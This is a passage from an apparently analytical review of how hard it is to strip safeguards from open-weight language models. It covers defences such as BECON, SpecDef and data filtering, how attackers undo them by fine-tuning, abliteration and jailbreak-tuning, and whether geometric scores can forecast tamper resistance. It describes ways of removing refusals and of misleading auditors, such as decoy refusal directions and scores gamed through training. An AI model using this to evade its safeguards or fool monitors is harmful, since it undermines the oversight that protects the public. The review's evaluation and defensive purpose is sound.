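For this reason, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, also try to make the harmful loss flat around the released weights. Their method, BECON, takes a small step of length ρ along the harmful gradient and penalises the resulting fall in the harmful loss, which is about ρ times the gradient's length. A second term raises an estimate of the condition number. The two terms should reinforce each other. An attacker could compensate for small gradients by taking larger steps, but one sharply curved direction limits how large those steps can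 be.

Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 20 per cent of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems. Without the defence, 23.9 per cent of its answers to malicious prompts were then harmful. Raising the condition number alone reduced this only to 20.1 per cent, while flattening alone reduced it to 10.4 per cent and both together to 3.7 per cent.

The benefit lasted for a limited number of passes through the data when the attacker used only harmful data. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

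| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

An auditor who stopped at ten passes would rank BECON first by a wide margin. At 20 passes RepNoise is ahead, and at 100 the three are within about three points of each other. Larger updates also weaken BECON's protection. With five passes, making each step five times as large raised its rate from 1.0 to 34.3 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. The method also lowered the model's scores on two reasoning tests by 3.7 to 4.6 points, though it had almost no effect on MMLU.

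### Why rescaling cancels the gain

The loss ½(1,000*a*² + *b*²) is slow to minimise by gradient descent only because of the choice of coordinates. If we replace *a* with *A* = √1,000 × *a*, the loss becomes ½(*A*² + *b*²), which has a condition number of 1, and gradient descent can reach the minimum in one step from any starting point. AdamW already does some of this by rescaling each weight's gradient, but that helps less when the steep directions each involve many weights.

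A developer can use the same freedom in reverse, to increase curvature. For example, a tiny network might compute *w*₂ × *w*₁ × *x*, with both weights equal to 1. Changing them to *w*₁ = 1,000 and *w*₂ = 0.001 leaves every output the same. But for a squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to *w*₂ is proportional to *w*₁², so it grows a millionfold.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, turn this into a defence called SpecDef. It multiplies the largest components of a few weight matrices by a factor α and inserts extra layers that compensate. Even at α = 1 billion, Llama 3.1 8B's scores on standard tests changed by at most about a point. At α = 10,000, every attempt to relearn hazardous biology made the model collapse within about 20 steps, at all five step sizes tested. SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning in the same way,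 which removes one of the main reasons to release a model's weights.

An attacker who recognises the trick can merge the extra layers back. Rosati and colleagues also prove more generally that an attacker can undo any defence that slows training by inflating the weights in this way. The attacker does this by spreading the inflation over additional layers, and the resources required grow only linearly with the size of the model. With one layer inflated by a factor of a billion, adding three layers brought accuracy on the biology questions to 61 per cent within 30 steps. When they altered every layer of a 360-million-parameter model by a factor of 100,000, undoing it required about four times as many parameters, which is inconvenient for a casual user but only a small obstacle for a determined one.

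### Data filtering as a contrast

Filtering the pretraining data aims to leave nothing for fine-tuning to recover, rather than to obstruct fine-tuning itself. O'Brien and colleagues flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of biological terms that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 papers. Their stronger filter deleted every flagged document. A weaker version passed flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

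The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in the original tests, but Rosati and colleagues later found much less resistance. They counted the steps each model needed to score over 60 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. At the largest step size they tried, an undefended Llama 3.1 8B needed 10 steps, a RepNoise model 33, a TAR model 66 and the strongly filtered model 126. At a third of that step size, the filtered model had still not passed 60 per cent after 510 steps, while the TAR model again needed 66.

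The two results measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues trained even their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50 per cent on these questions, so an attack that takes a filtered model past 60 per cent in 126 steps has probably taught it something about the test as well as about biology. A model can score 46 per cent on the test just by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions whose answers other models could guess without seeing the question, and also scored answers one at a time instead of as a list of options. The 10,000-step figure is the better guide to knowledge, but an auditor should not expect it to hold under every attack and every test.

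Filtered models can still answer questions when the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this and also made the models more resistant to worked examples in the prompt. But no combination of defenses worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given such a passage with each question. Adding false information did not help either. When O'Brien and colleagues mixed rewritten, incorrect biology papers into the last phase of training, the filtered models' test scores often rose.

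### Obstructed training and absent capability

A model can be slow to learn something harmful because it has a long way to go or because the path is difficult. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, give a bound that contains both causes. They add up a model's excess error over the whole course of relearning, and show that for a convex loss and gradient descent the total is at most

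κ × (loss on the forgotten data now − lowest achievable loss).

A model with κ = 100 and a loss gap of 1 has the same bound as one with κ = 20 and a gap of 5. Most of the difficulty in the first model comes from κ, which rescaling can reduce, while more of the difficulty in the second comes from the loss gap, which reflects what the model lacks. A score based only on the product of κ and the gap, or only on the observed delay, cannot distinguish the two models. The bound is also just an upper limit, and the loss of a real language model is not convex.

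Geometric scores are also hard to interpret on defended models because the same reading can have opposite meanings. In the curvature scores discussed earlier, sharp curvature in the refusal loss suggests a fragile safeguard, whereas immunisation protects a model by making the harmful loss sharply curved. The Fisher estimate averages squared gradients, so TAR's huge early gradients would make it large on hazardous text, while BECON's flattening would make it small on harmful answers. Yet both defences delay some attacks and fail against stronger ones. SpecDef can set the largest curvature to almost any value without changing the model's answers.

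Activation scores can mislead in the same way. Kuo and colleagues plotted the activations of three versions of a small Llama model after abliteration. Harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart in the TAR model, the most resistant of the three. The Geometric Fragility Score treats wide separation in late layers as a sign of fragility, so that part of the score would have ranked the models backwards. This evidence comes from one set of plots, without measured distances. A score based on refusal would have nothing to measure in the filtered models, because O'Brien and colleagues gave them no refusal training.

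An experiment by Rosati and colleagues shows how much of a model's apparent resistance can come from the path that fine-tuning takes. With very small steps, a RepNoise model was still harmless after about 2,600 steps of harmful fine-tuning. They then applied a mild version of SpecDef, which changed neither the model's answers nor its knowledge, and the same attack succeeded in about 40 steps. They suggest that RepNoise works by reducing curvature and that SpecDef reversed this reduction.

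An auditor can look for this kind of obstruction by fine-tuning a copy of the model on text that does not contain the missing knowledge. Qi and colleagues argue that if the knowledge then returns, the model never lost it. The TAR model regained most of its biology knowledge after training on text that its unlearning was supposed to leave alone, and training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. The filtered models gained nothing from similar training on encyclopedia text. However, a model that doesn't recover the knowledge in this test may still have it, because some unlearned models, as noted earlier, recover only when trained on relevant text.

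## Checking whether a forecast can be relied on

A geometric score is useful to an auditor only if it correctly ranks models that were not used to design it. None of the scores discussed so far has passed such a test. Researchers in a neighbouring field have more experience with these tests. They tried to predict generalisation, which is how well a trained network handles new data, often from the sharpness of the loss around the network's weights.

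### An older forecasting problem

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) reports that the evidence for such measures usually came from a few models, often on toy problems. The study computed 40 measures on a large set of networks and found that some easily picked up spurious correlations. Testing many measures also risks false positives. If 40 worthless measures each have a 5 per cent chance of looking significant, two will do so on average.

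*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and argued against judging them by averages. It grouped the pairs by the one setting that differed between them. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, but none reliably predicted the effect of changes in a network's width and depth. An average can hide such a failure. A score that ranks 90 per cent of pairs correctly in four groups and 40 per cent in a fifth averages 80 per cent, even though it is worse than chance in the fifth group. For tamper resistance, the groups would be model families and attack types, and the result for the worst group matters most.

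The problem is not fully solved. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pairings of a sharpness measure with a complexity measure. Well-chosen pairs explained generalisation well in a range of settings, but the results depended heavily on how far the researchers moved the weights to measure sharpness, and some failures remained.

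### Running the test

The designers of a score have to fix every detail, including the prompt format, which layers it uses and how it weights them, before anyone attacks the test models. If they test several versions against the outcomes and report the best, the score will look more accurate than it is.

Researchers checking a forecast also have to define the outcome it predicts, which should be the attack budget needed to break the safeguard while keeping the model useful. One test of usefulness is usually enough. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10 per cent, its scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10 per cent in 79 to 89 per cent of cases.

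Models in one family share much of their training, so a score can predict well just by reflecting which family a model belongs to. The designers should therefore set any adjustable parts of the score on some families and test it on others, and should also hold out whole types of attack. In TamperBench, a defence called CRL lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but under malicious attacks the average was 0.85 with or without it. A score checked only against harmless fine-tuning could rate the CRL model as resistant, even though that holds only for accidental damage. Weight edits need separate testing too, since models trained to resist fine-tuning can still fail against abliteration. Training against the edit itself can help. In work that Young reviews, it cut the success rate of removing the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B from 53 to 10 per cent.

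The score then has to predict better than measures that are easier to obtain, such as the model's initial refusal rate, the average for its model family and the result of a short trial fine-tune. The fairest test is to fit one prediction using only these measures and another that adds the score, then compare their errors on the held-out families.

Forecasts based on family averages could be improved, though a score may not be able to capture all of the remaining variation. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma 3 12B with their originals. In many categories of misbehaviour, the standard deviation across versions was larger than the average change. Versions of one model share the same original, so a score computed from the original alone cannot explain why they differ.

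The designers of a score can check whether its safety-related part contributes anything by recomputing the score with random directions in place of the safety-related ones. If the random version forecasts equally well, the score probably measures something else about the model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used a similar control. Removing the refusal direction from four models cut refusal rates from 92 per cent or more to 6 per cent or less, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

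### How many models it takes

Suppose an auditor rates *n* independent models as safe and none of them fails when attacked. If the true failure rate among such models is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. Ten models without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of over 25 per cent. Bringing the limit down to 5 per cent takes about 60 models if none fails, and about 93 if one does.

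Related models count for less. With *m* models in each family and a correlation of *r* between the outcomes of models in the same family, *n* models are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Sixty models in six families of ten, with *r* = 0.5, are worth about 11.

A study needs fewer models to detect a stronger correlation between score and outcome. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level, the study needs about 14 independent models if the true correlation is 0.7, 29 if it is 0.5 and 85 if it is 0.3. TamperBench, one of the larger comparisons, has 21 models from three families.

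### The published scores

Among the five initially safe models that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned, Gemma had the lowest Geometric Fragility Score and was the only one whose safeguards survived training on 200 examples. Tulu had the highest score and was the first to fail. A random ranking would put Gemma lowest one time in five, and would also put Tulu highest one time in 20. But these are the two most favourable results among seven training sizes. Gemma was also the only model of its family in the test, so the family name would have predicted its survival equally well.

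The fine-tuning test of VISAGE used two models, and a random ranking of two models is correct half the time. A random ranking would be correct one time in six with three models and one time in 120 with five.

FRAG has the largest sample. Chen and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.78 with relearning across 30 checkpoints. An approximate 95 per cent interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation *r* into

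*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3). Here *z* is −1.05 and the standard error is 0.19. Converting *z* ± 1.96 standard errors back gives an interval from about −0.58 to −0.89, which would be good evidence if the 30 points were independent.

The checkpoints are not independent, because they come from two sizes of Llama 3.2, five unlearning methods and three forget sets, all with a single random seed. If the three forget sets for each method and model count as one observation, *n* is 10 and the confidence interval for the correlation widens to between −0.30 and −0.95. Even this treats the two model sizes as unrelated. We cannot tell from these data how FRAG would do on another model family. Without the checkpoints from Chen and colleagues' own pruning method, the correlation calculated from the printed scores is about −0.30. Even if the remaining 24 checkpoints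 are independent, its interval runs from −0.63 to +0.12, so it is compatible with no relationship.

Small samples also make negative results weak evidence. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* compared the depth at which four untouched models last write their refusal direction with the depth at which refusal recovers after an attack. The rank correlation was zero, but four models are too few to rule out a useful relationship.

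### Predicting from trial attacks

The strongest alternative to a geometric score is to attack a copy of the model. The fullest study of what such attacks can predict is *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025). They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They also used nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything.

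Each model faced 11 attacks. Five used only prompts. The other six were tampering attacks, which altered the model's embeddings or later activations, pruned its weights, or fine-tuned it on harmless or relevant text. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the best checkpoint from each method. The original model scored 0.70, and guessing would score 0.25. The unlearning score is lost biology knowledge minus lost general ability, and the ideal score is 1.

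| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
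| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Accuracy before the tampering attacks was a poor predictor of accuracy afterward. The ELM model had the lowest accuracy before the attacks and the highest after them. TAR resisted the attacks best, but its answers were often barely fluent, which its unlearning score reflects.

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning took at most 16 steps to undo every method that preserved the model's usefulness, but four of the nine fine-tuning runs they list lasted 25 or 50 steps. The conclusion does not depend on those longer runs, however. A run of just one step on non-hazardous biology text raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

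The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Staff of the UK AI Safety Institute then ran an attack that the other researchers could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Tampering therefore gives a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, though sometimes a very loose one. For circuit breaking, tampering reached 0.66 and the best prompt attack reached 0.28. Fine-tuning also beat the prompt attacks on eight of the nine refusal models, the exception being the one trained to comply. Nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two kinds of attack.

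Three principal components explained 89 per cent of the variation in attack success across the unlearned models, so a few well-chosen attacks can stand in for many. For the refusal models, three components explained 96 per cent, which is less surprising because nine models can produce at most eight components. The leading component for the unlearned models separated hostile fine-tuning from the other attacks, so an auditor who leaves out hostile fine-tuning would miss the largest source of variation.

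Of the researchers discussed here, Che and colleagues also came closest to the validation procedure above. They predicted the success of the strongest prompt attack from the results of a few other attacks, each time holding out every model made by one unlearning method. The best three prompt attacks explained 77 per cent of the variation, and the best three attacks of any kind explained 82 per cent. The improvement is only weak evidence that tampering attacks help prediction, because the wider search included every combination of three prompt attacks and so could not do worse. The predictions also carried over poorly to the institute's own biology test, where most tampering attacks added little to what WMDP accuracy already predicted.

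These results come from a single base model and mostly concern predicting prompt attacks. For an open-weight release, the threat is tampering, and the success of one tampering attack is harder to predict from that of another. The success rates of prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, while correlations among tampering attacks were generally weaker and varied more, even between different kinds of hostile fine-tuning. A short trial attack can show that a model's safeguards are easy to remove, but if it fails, the model may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

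### What a trial costs

A thorough search takes a lot of computation. TamperBench's fine-tuning attacks can total 327,680 steps for one model, about 20,000 times as many as a 16-step trial. In Che's study, the fine-tuning attacks took 1 to 16 forward and backward passes, while the most demanding prompt attack took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes.

A geometric score does not always take less compute than such a trial. The Geometric Fragility Score requires running 1,000 prompts through two models, while one of Che's 16-step trials trains on 64 examples, each seen twice. The training examples are longer, a backward pass takes more compute than a forward one, and the auditor has to grade the attacked model's answers, but both the score and the trial are small jobs. FRAG saves half an hour on a small model, but that would hardly matter to an auditor with one model to check before release.

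A validated score would still be useful when there are many models to check. A developer could compute it for hundreds of checkpoints during training and attack only the most doubtful ones. It would also help an auditor who can run a very large model but lacks the computer memory to fine-tune it, or who is not allowed to create a compromised copy. The most useful score would predict weaknesses that short trials miss, for example in a model whose defence delays the effect of fine-tuning for several hundred steps. Validating it for that purpose would require long attacks on many such models.

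### When the score becomes a target

Even a validated score can become unreliable once developers train their models to improve it. The validation would cover models whose scores were a by-product of ordinary training. Training directly on the score may improve it without strengthening the safeguard, as happened when Song and colleagues trained models to have a low J-Access score.

Scores based on curvature are especially easy to change. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) studies a common approximation to the flatness of a classifier's last layer. This layer has one row of weights for each possible answer, and the answers' probabilities depend only on the differences between rows. If a layer has two rows of one weight each, 1 and −1, adding 10 to both gives 11 and 9 and leaves every prediction the same. But the approximation is proportional to the sum of the squared weights,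 which grows from 2 to 202, so the model looks 101 times sharper. Adding larger and larger numbers would raise this sum without limit.

Opazo also trained pairs of models that made identical predictions but had different values of this approximation. When the models were trained to reduce it, their predictions drifted apart. Subtracting the average row from every row fixes this fault, but other changes to the weights can have similar effects. Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef, which inflates curvature while preserving a model's answers, takes under 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model.

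Developers can manipulate activation scores as well. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that adds a decoy signal, at right angles to the refusal direction, whenever a prompt is harmful. An attacker who estimates that direction from activations then removes the decoy instead. The decoy could also mislead an auditor whose score uses the same estimate.

Improving a geometric measure can make behaviour worse. *More Data, Worse Decisions?* (2026) studied how neural networks combine datasets, which is a different problem from refusal, and penalised a geometric mismatch between the datasets. The strongest direct penalty reduced the mismatch by 0.017 but raised the rate of harmful decisions, as defined by the task, by 24 percentage points. Weaker penalties had no clear effect on harm.

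The evidence on flatness as a training target is mixed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes research linking resistance to relearning with sharpness-aware training, which seeks weights where the loss stays low even after the most damaging small change. This is plausible because relearning begins with small changes to the weights. But sharpness-aware training made little difference when Rosati and colleagues tested it with NPO, the preference-based unlearning method. Across the four step sizes at which the attack succeeded, models relearned the biology in 43 to 73 steps with sharpness-aware training and 40 to 66 without it, so an attacker who chose the best step size would have needed three extra steps.

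Other studies from 2026 are more favourable. *RefusalGuard* (2026) penalises the part of each fine-tuning edit that lies in the refusal subspace, and it lowered attack success more than the alternatives did on both models tested. It protects only users who agree to fine-tune that way. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) trained models on refusals with either 8 or 16 different openings. More variety raised the stable rank, a measure of how many directions a matrix spreads its energy over, and made refusal harder to remove. At the most vulnerable point in training, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate by 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. Changing the training data this way is less open to manipulation than optimising the stable rank directly. The result covers only one type of attack and may not hold for an attacker who fine-tunes the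 model.

Chen and colleagues' pruning method, which uses the same principle as FRAG, also reduced relearning, but it made the model considerably less useful. Geometric targets can therefore help when they change something an attack depends on, but an auditor cannot tell from a better score alone whether they have. After a developer trains on such targets, the auditor would have to validate the score again on models trained the same way, using attacks the developer did not train against.

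## Using the result in a release decision

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to judge how much harm the model could do without its safeguards and how likely someone is to remove them. A geometric score could inform only the judgement about removal. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab assumed in their published tampering tests that the safeguards would be removed, and tried to measure what the model could then do.

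### Who tests for tampering

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from January to October 2025. Only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss included tampering tests. The other nine families were Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, LG's EXAONE Deep, LLaDA-8B and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. None of the ten reports mentioned training for tamper resistance, staged release or ways of tracing copies, though six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may do more than they report. They worry that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to build superficial safeguards that do well on ordinary evaluations.

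Thinking Machines Lab tested the effects of tampering on Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, before releasing it in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes versions with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The company also ran a fine-tuning study and gave four outside organisations early access. The card advises users to add their own filters and not to rely on the model's refusals alone.

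### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how dangerous they could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. Using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, they trained one version to stop refusing. With a little tuning, this training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They trained another version on biology tasks with a web browser, and a third on 264 hacking exercises with a computer terminal.

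The biology version was compared with OpenAI's closed model o3, in a form that does not refuse, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. On one of OpenAI's tests, which asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the biology version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 per cent.

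Training on hacking exercises changed much less. The gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and no version completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so even a perfect forecast of how long its refusals would last would have been irrelevant to this part of the risk.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell short of "High" capability in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The card also reports that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release. The reasoning did not depend on how many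 steps an attacker would need to remove the refusals.

The study could have underestimated the danger. It used little training data and basic tools, and it did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had removed from pretraining. It tested the rival open models without fine-tuning them, which probably made gpt-oss's lead look larger than it was. The results also raise doubts about light data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss was about as good at biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose data had not been cut this way. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed far more of the relevant text, and Casper and colleagues suspect that details like this decide whether filtering works.

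### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) attacked a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Llama model trained to imitate the full one. They used jailbreak-tuning, the type of attack that did best in TamperBench, with 1,500 harmful examples and as many harmless ones. They trained closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same way, through those companies' fine-tuning services. Before the attack, the models refused almost every request, and none scored above 6 per cent for harmfulness on StrongREJECT. Afterwards, all four scored over 80 per cent. Another attacked copy of the DeepSeek model scored 93 per cent, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers were noticeably worse, so the score overstated its usefulness to an attacker.

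Murphy and colleagues conclude from this that developers should test a model before and after its safety training, and assess the risk as if the model would help with any request to the best of its ability. Under this strict rule, a removable safeguard does not affect the decision. A geometric score could matter only if it gave good reason to relax the rule for a particular model.

Weak safeguards can also fail without tampering. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the same research group, FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with prompts alone in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. When prompts work this well, an attacker has little reason to modify the weights, and a forecast of tamper resistance adds almost nothing to the release decision.

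Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, tested a later version of the model and found that jailbreaks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's external guardrails improved the model's robustness by 18 to 47 points, but they don't come with downloaded weights. Concordia AI had access to the model only through its API, so Concordia could test it without guardrails but could not alter the weights to see how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

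### Release policies, stages and tracing

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argued in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, that existing governance frameworks could not deal with safeguards that fine-tuning removes. Some companies have since written their own release rules. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a policy that DeepSeek published in December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts each model into one of three tiers in each area. DeepSeek may release a model that ranks below the strongest open-weight model in its reference set. A model that matches or exceeds the strongest one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. DeepSeek will publish the weights of a model at the global frontier only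 with documented evidence of a safety margin below its red lines.

The policy requires models meant for open release to be tested without service-level guardrails. Cheng Qian (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, adds that in the middle tier DeepSeek will prefer safeguards that still work after release and will consider releasing in stages. Neither account mentions tests on fine-tuned copies or measurements of a model's internals. But DeepSeek can't tell which safeguards still work after release unless it measures their tamper resistance. Cheng Qian also lists the size of the safety margin as hard to quantify. A validated forecast could help with both problems, although a long attack on a copy would give more direct evidence.

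Staged release gives a developer time to collect such evidence. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes starting with limited access to a hosted model, then widening it to monitored public access before publishing the weights. Before publication, the developer can also offer a fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt the model while the developer keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can withdraw access. Casper and colleagues note that a developer at this stage has reason not to restrict the training data, because the aim is to see how people would misuse an open model. The developer could also record which customers' training weakens refusals and compare the results with a forecast made beforehand. Thinking Machines Lab does not specify what evidence should justify moving to the next stage.

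Partial technical protections are less promising. A developer can keep some of a model's layers on its own server, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions. Running a model in encrypted form is practical only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters.

After a model is released, the remaining option is to trace its copies. Some methods infer from the weights which models descend from which, and others embed a watermark. Fine-tuning, pruning, merging and quantisation can each make current watermarks undetectable. Checking every pair of models on a platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Tracing can't recall a released model, but it could show how soon modified copies appeared and how widely they spread. That would be another way to check a forecast.

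### When the capability is missing or available elsewhere

The decision to release gpt-oss rested partly on the argument that removable safeguards matter little when a model can't do much harm without them. If a model knows nothing useful about weapons, removing its refusals won't help an attacker build one. This argument works well for small, weak models, and when it holds, an auditor doesn't need to measure tamper resistance.

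The argument from missing capability weakens over time, because a capability test covers only the tools and training available when it is run, while the weights stay in circulation. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged that the best models were well below the level of expert hackers. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines Lab, Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Wallace and colleagues had foreseen that even small open models might become highly capable, and wrote that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as training that prevents certain kinds of fine-tuning. Tamper resistance therefore becomes more valuable as the argument from missing capability weakens.

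Thinking Machines Lab used a related argument when it released Inkling, concluding that the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. An attacker who can already download an equally dangerous model gains little from another one. The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

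A more serious objection is that small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases scores three points higher than the last on a test of hazardous ability, no single release stands out, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to weigh the absolute risk as well as the added risk. DeepSeek's lowest tier has the same problem, because each stronger open model added to the reference set raises the limit below which DeepSeek can release without the further analysis. The comparison also assumes that someone has measured the existing models properly, but nine of the ten reports Casper and colleagues read contained no tampering tests.

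Concordia AI also points out that a model with less dangerous capability isn't necessarily less risky in use. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 ranked below the strongest open models in every area of danger, but attackers could get past its safeguards fairly easily. A slightly less capable model that anyone can misuse may do more harm than a more capable one that few people can misuse. Tamper resistance therefore matters most for models that are capable enough to be dangerous and offer attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere.

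### What a reassuring score would be worth

Suppose 5 per cent of such models are resistant under a stated attack budget and the rest are fragile. Suppose also that a score classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly, although no published score has shown such accuracy.

Among 1,000 models, 50 are resistant and 950 are fragile. The score is reassuring for 45 of the resistant models and, by mistake, for 95 of the fragile ones. That makes 140 reassuring results, of which 95, or 68 per cent, belong to fragile models. The mistakes outnumber the correct results because there are so many more fragile models to be mistaken about. With *r* for the share of resistant models and *a* for the accuracy, the chance that a model with a reassuring score is fragile is

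(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) + *ra*].

The answer depends heavily on *r*:

| Share of models that are resistant | Chance of fragility after a reassuring score | Chance of fragility after a worrying score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 31% | 97% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 3% | 69% |

The true share of models that withstand tampering is unknown, but it is probably low for any serious attack budget. All 21 models in TamperBench failed, though even if the models were independent, that result would rule out only shares above about 13 per cent. The share depends on the budget because more models withstand 50 steps than 5,000.

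A more accurate score could bring the 68 per cent down to 5, but it would have to rate no more than one fragile model in 400 as resistant while still recognising 90 per cent of the resistant ones. By the 3/*n* rule from the discussion of validation, establishing such a low error rate would require testing about 1,200 independent fragile models without a single mistake.

Combining the score with a short trial attack is more practical. Suppose the trial breaks 80 per cent of fragile models and no resistant ones. Used alone, it leaves 190 fragile models and 50 resistant ones, so 79 per cent of the models that survive it are fragile. Among the 140 models with reassuring scores, it leaves 19 fragile models and 45 resistant ones, which lowers the fragile share to 30 per cent. This works only if the errors of the score and the trial are unrelated. A defence that delays fine-tuning could allow a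 fragile model to pass both. If all 95 fragile models with reassuring scores also survived the trial, the fragile share would be 68 per cent, the same as with the score alone.

To be useful, a score must also be able to change the decision. Suppose releasing a fragile model does 100 units of harm, releasing a resistant one does none, and the benefit of release is the same for both. A developer who releases when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm needs a benefit above 95 units without the score, above 68 after a reassuring result and above 99.4 after a worrying one. The score can therefore change the decision only if the benefit is between 68 and 99.4 units. The developer should hold the model back if the benefit is lower and release it if the benefit is higher, whatever the score. If the model has little dangerous capability, the harm is small and the benefit probably exceeds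 it whatever the score.

### Uses that can tolerate mistakes

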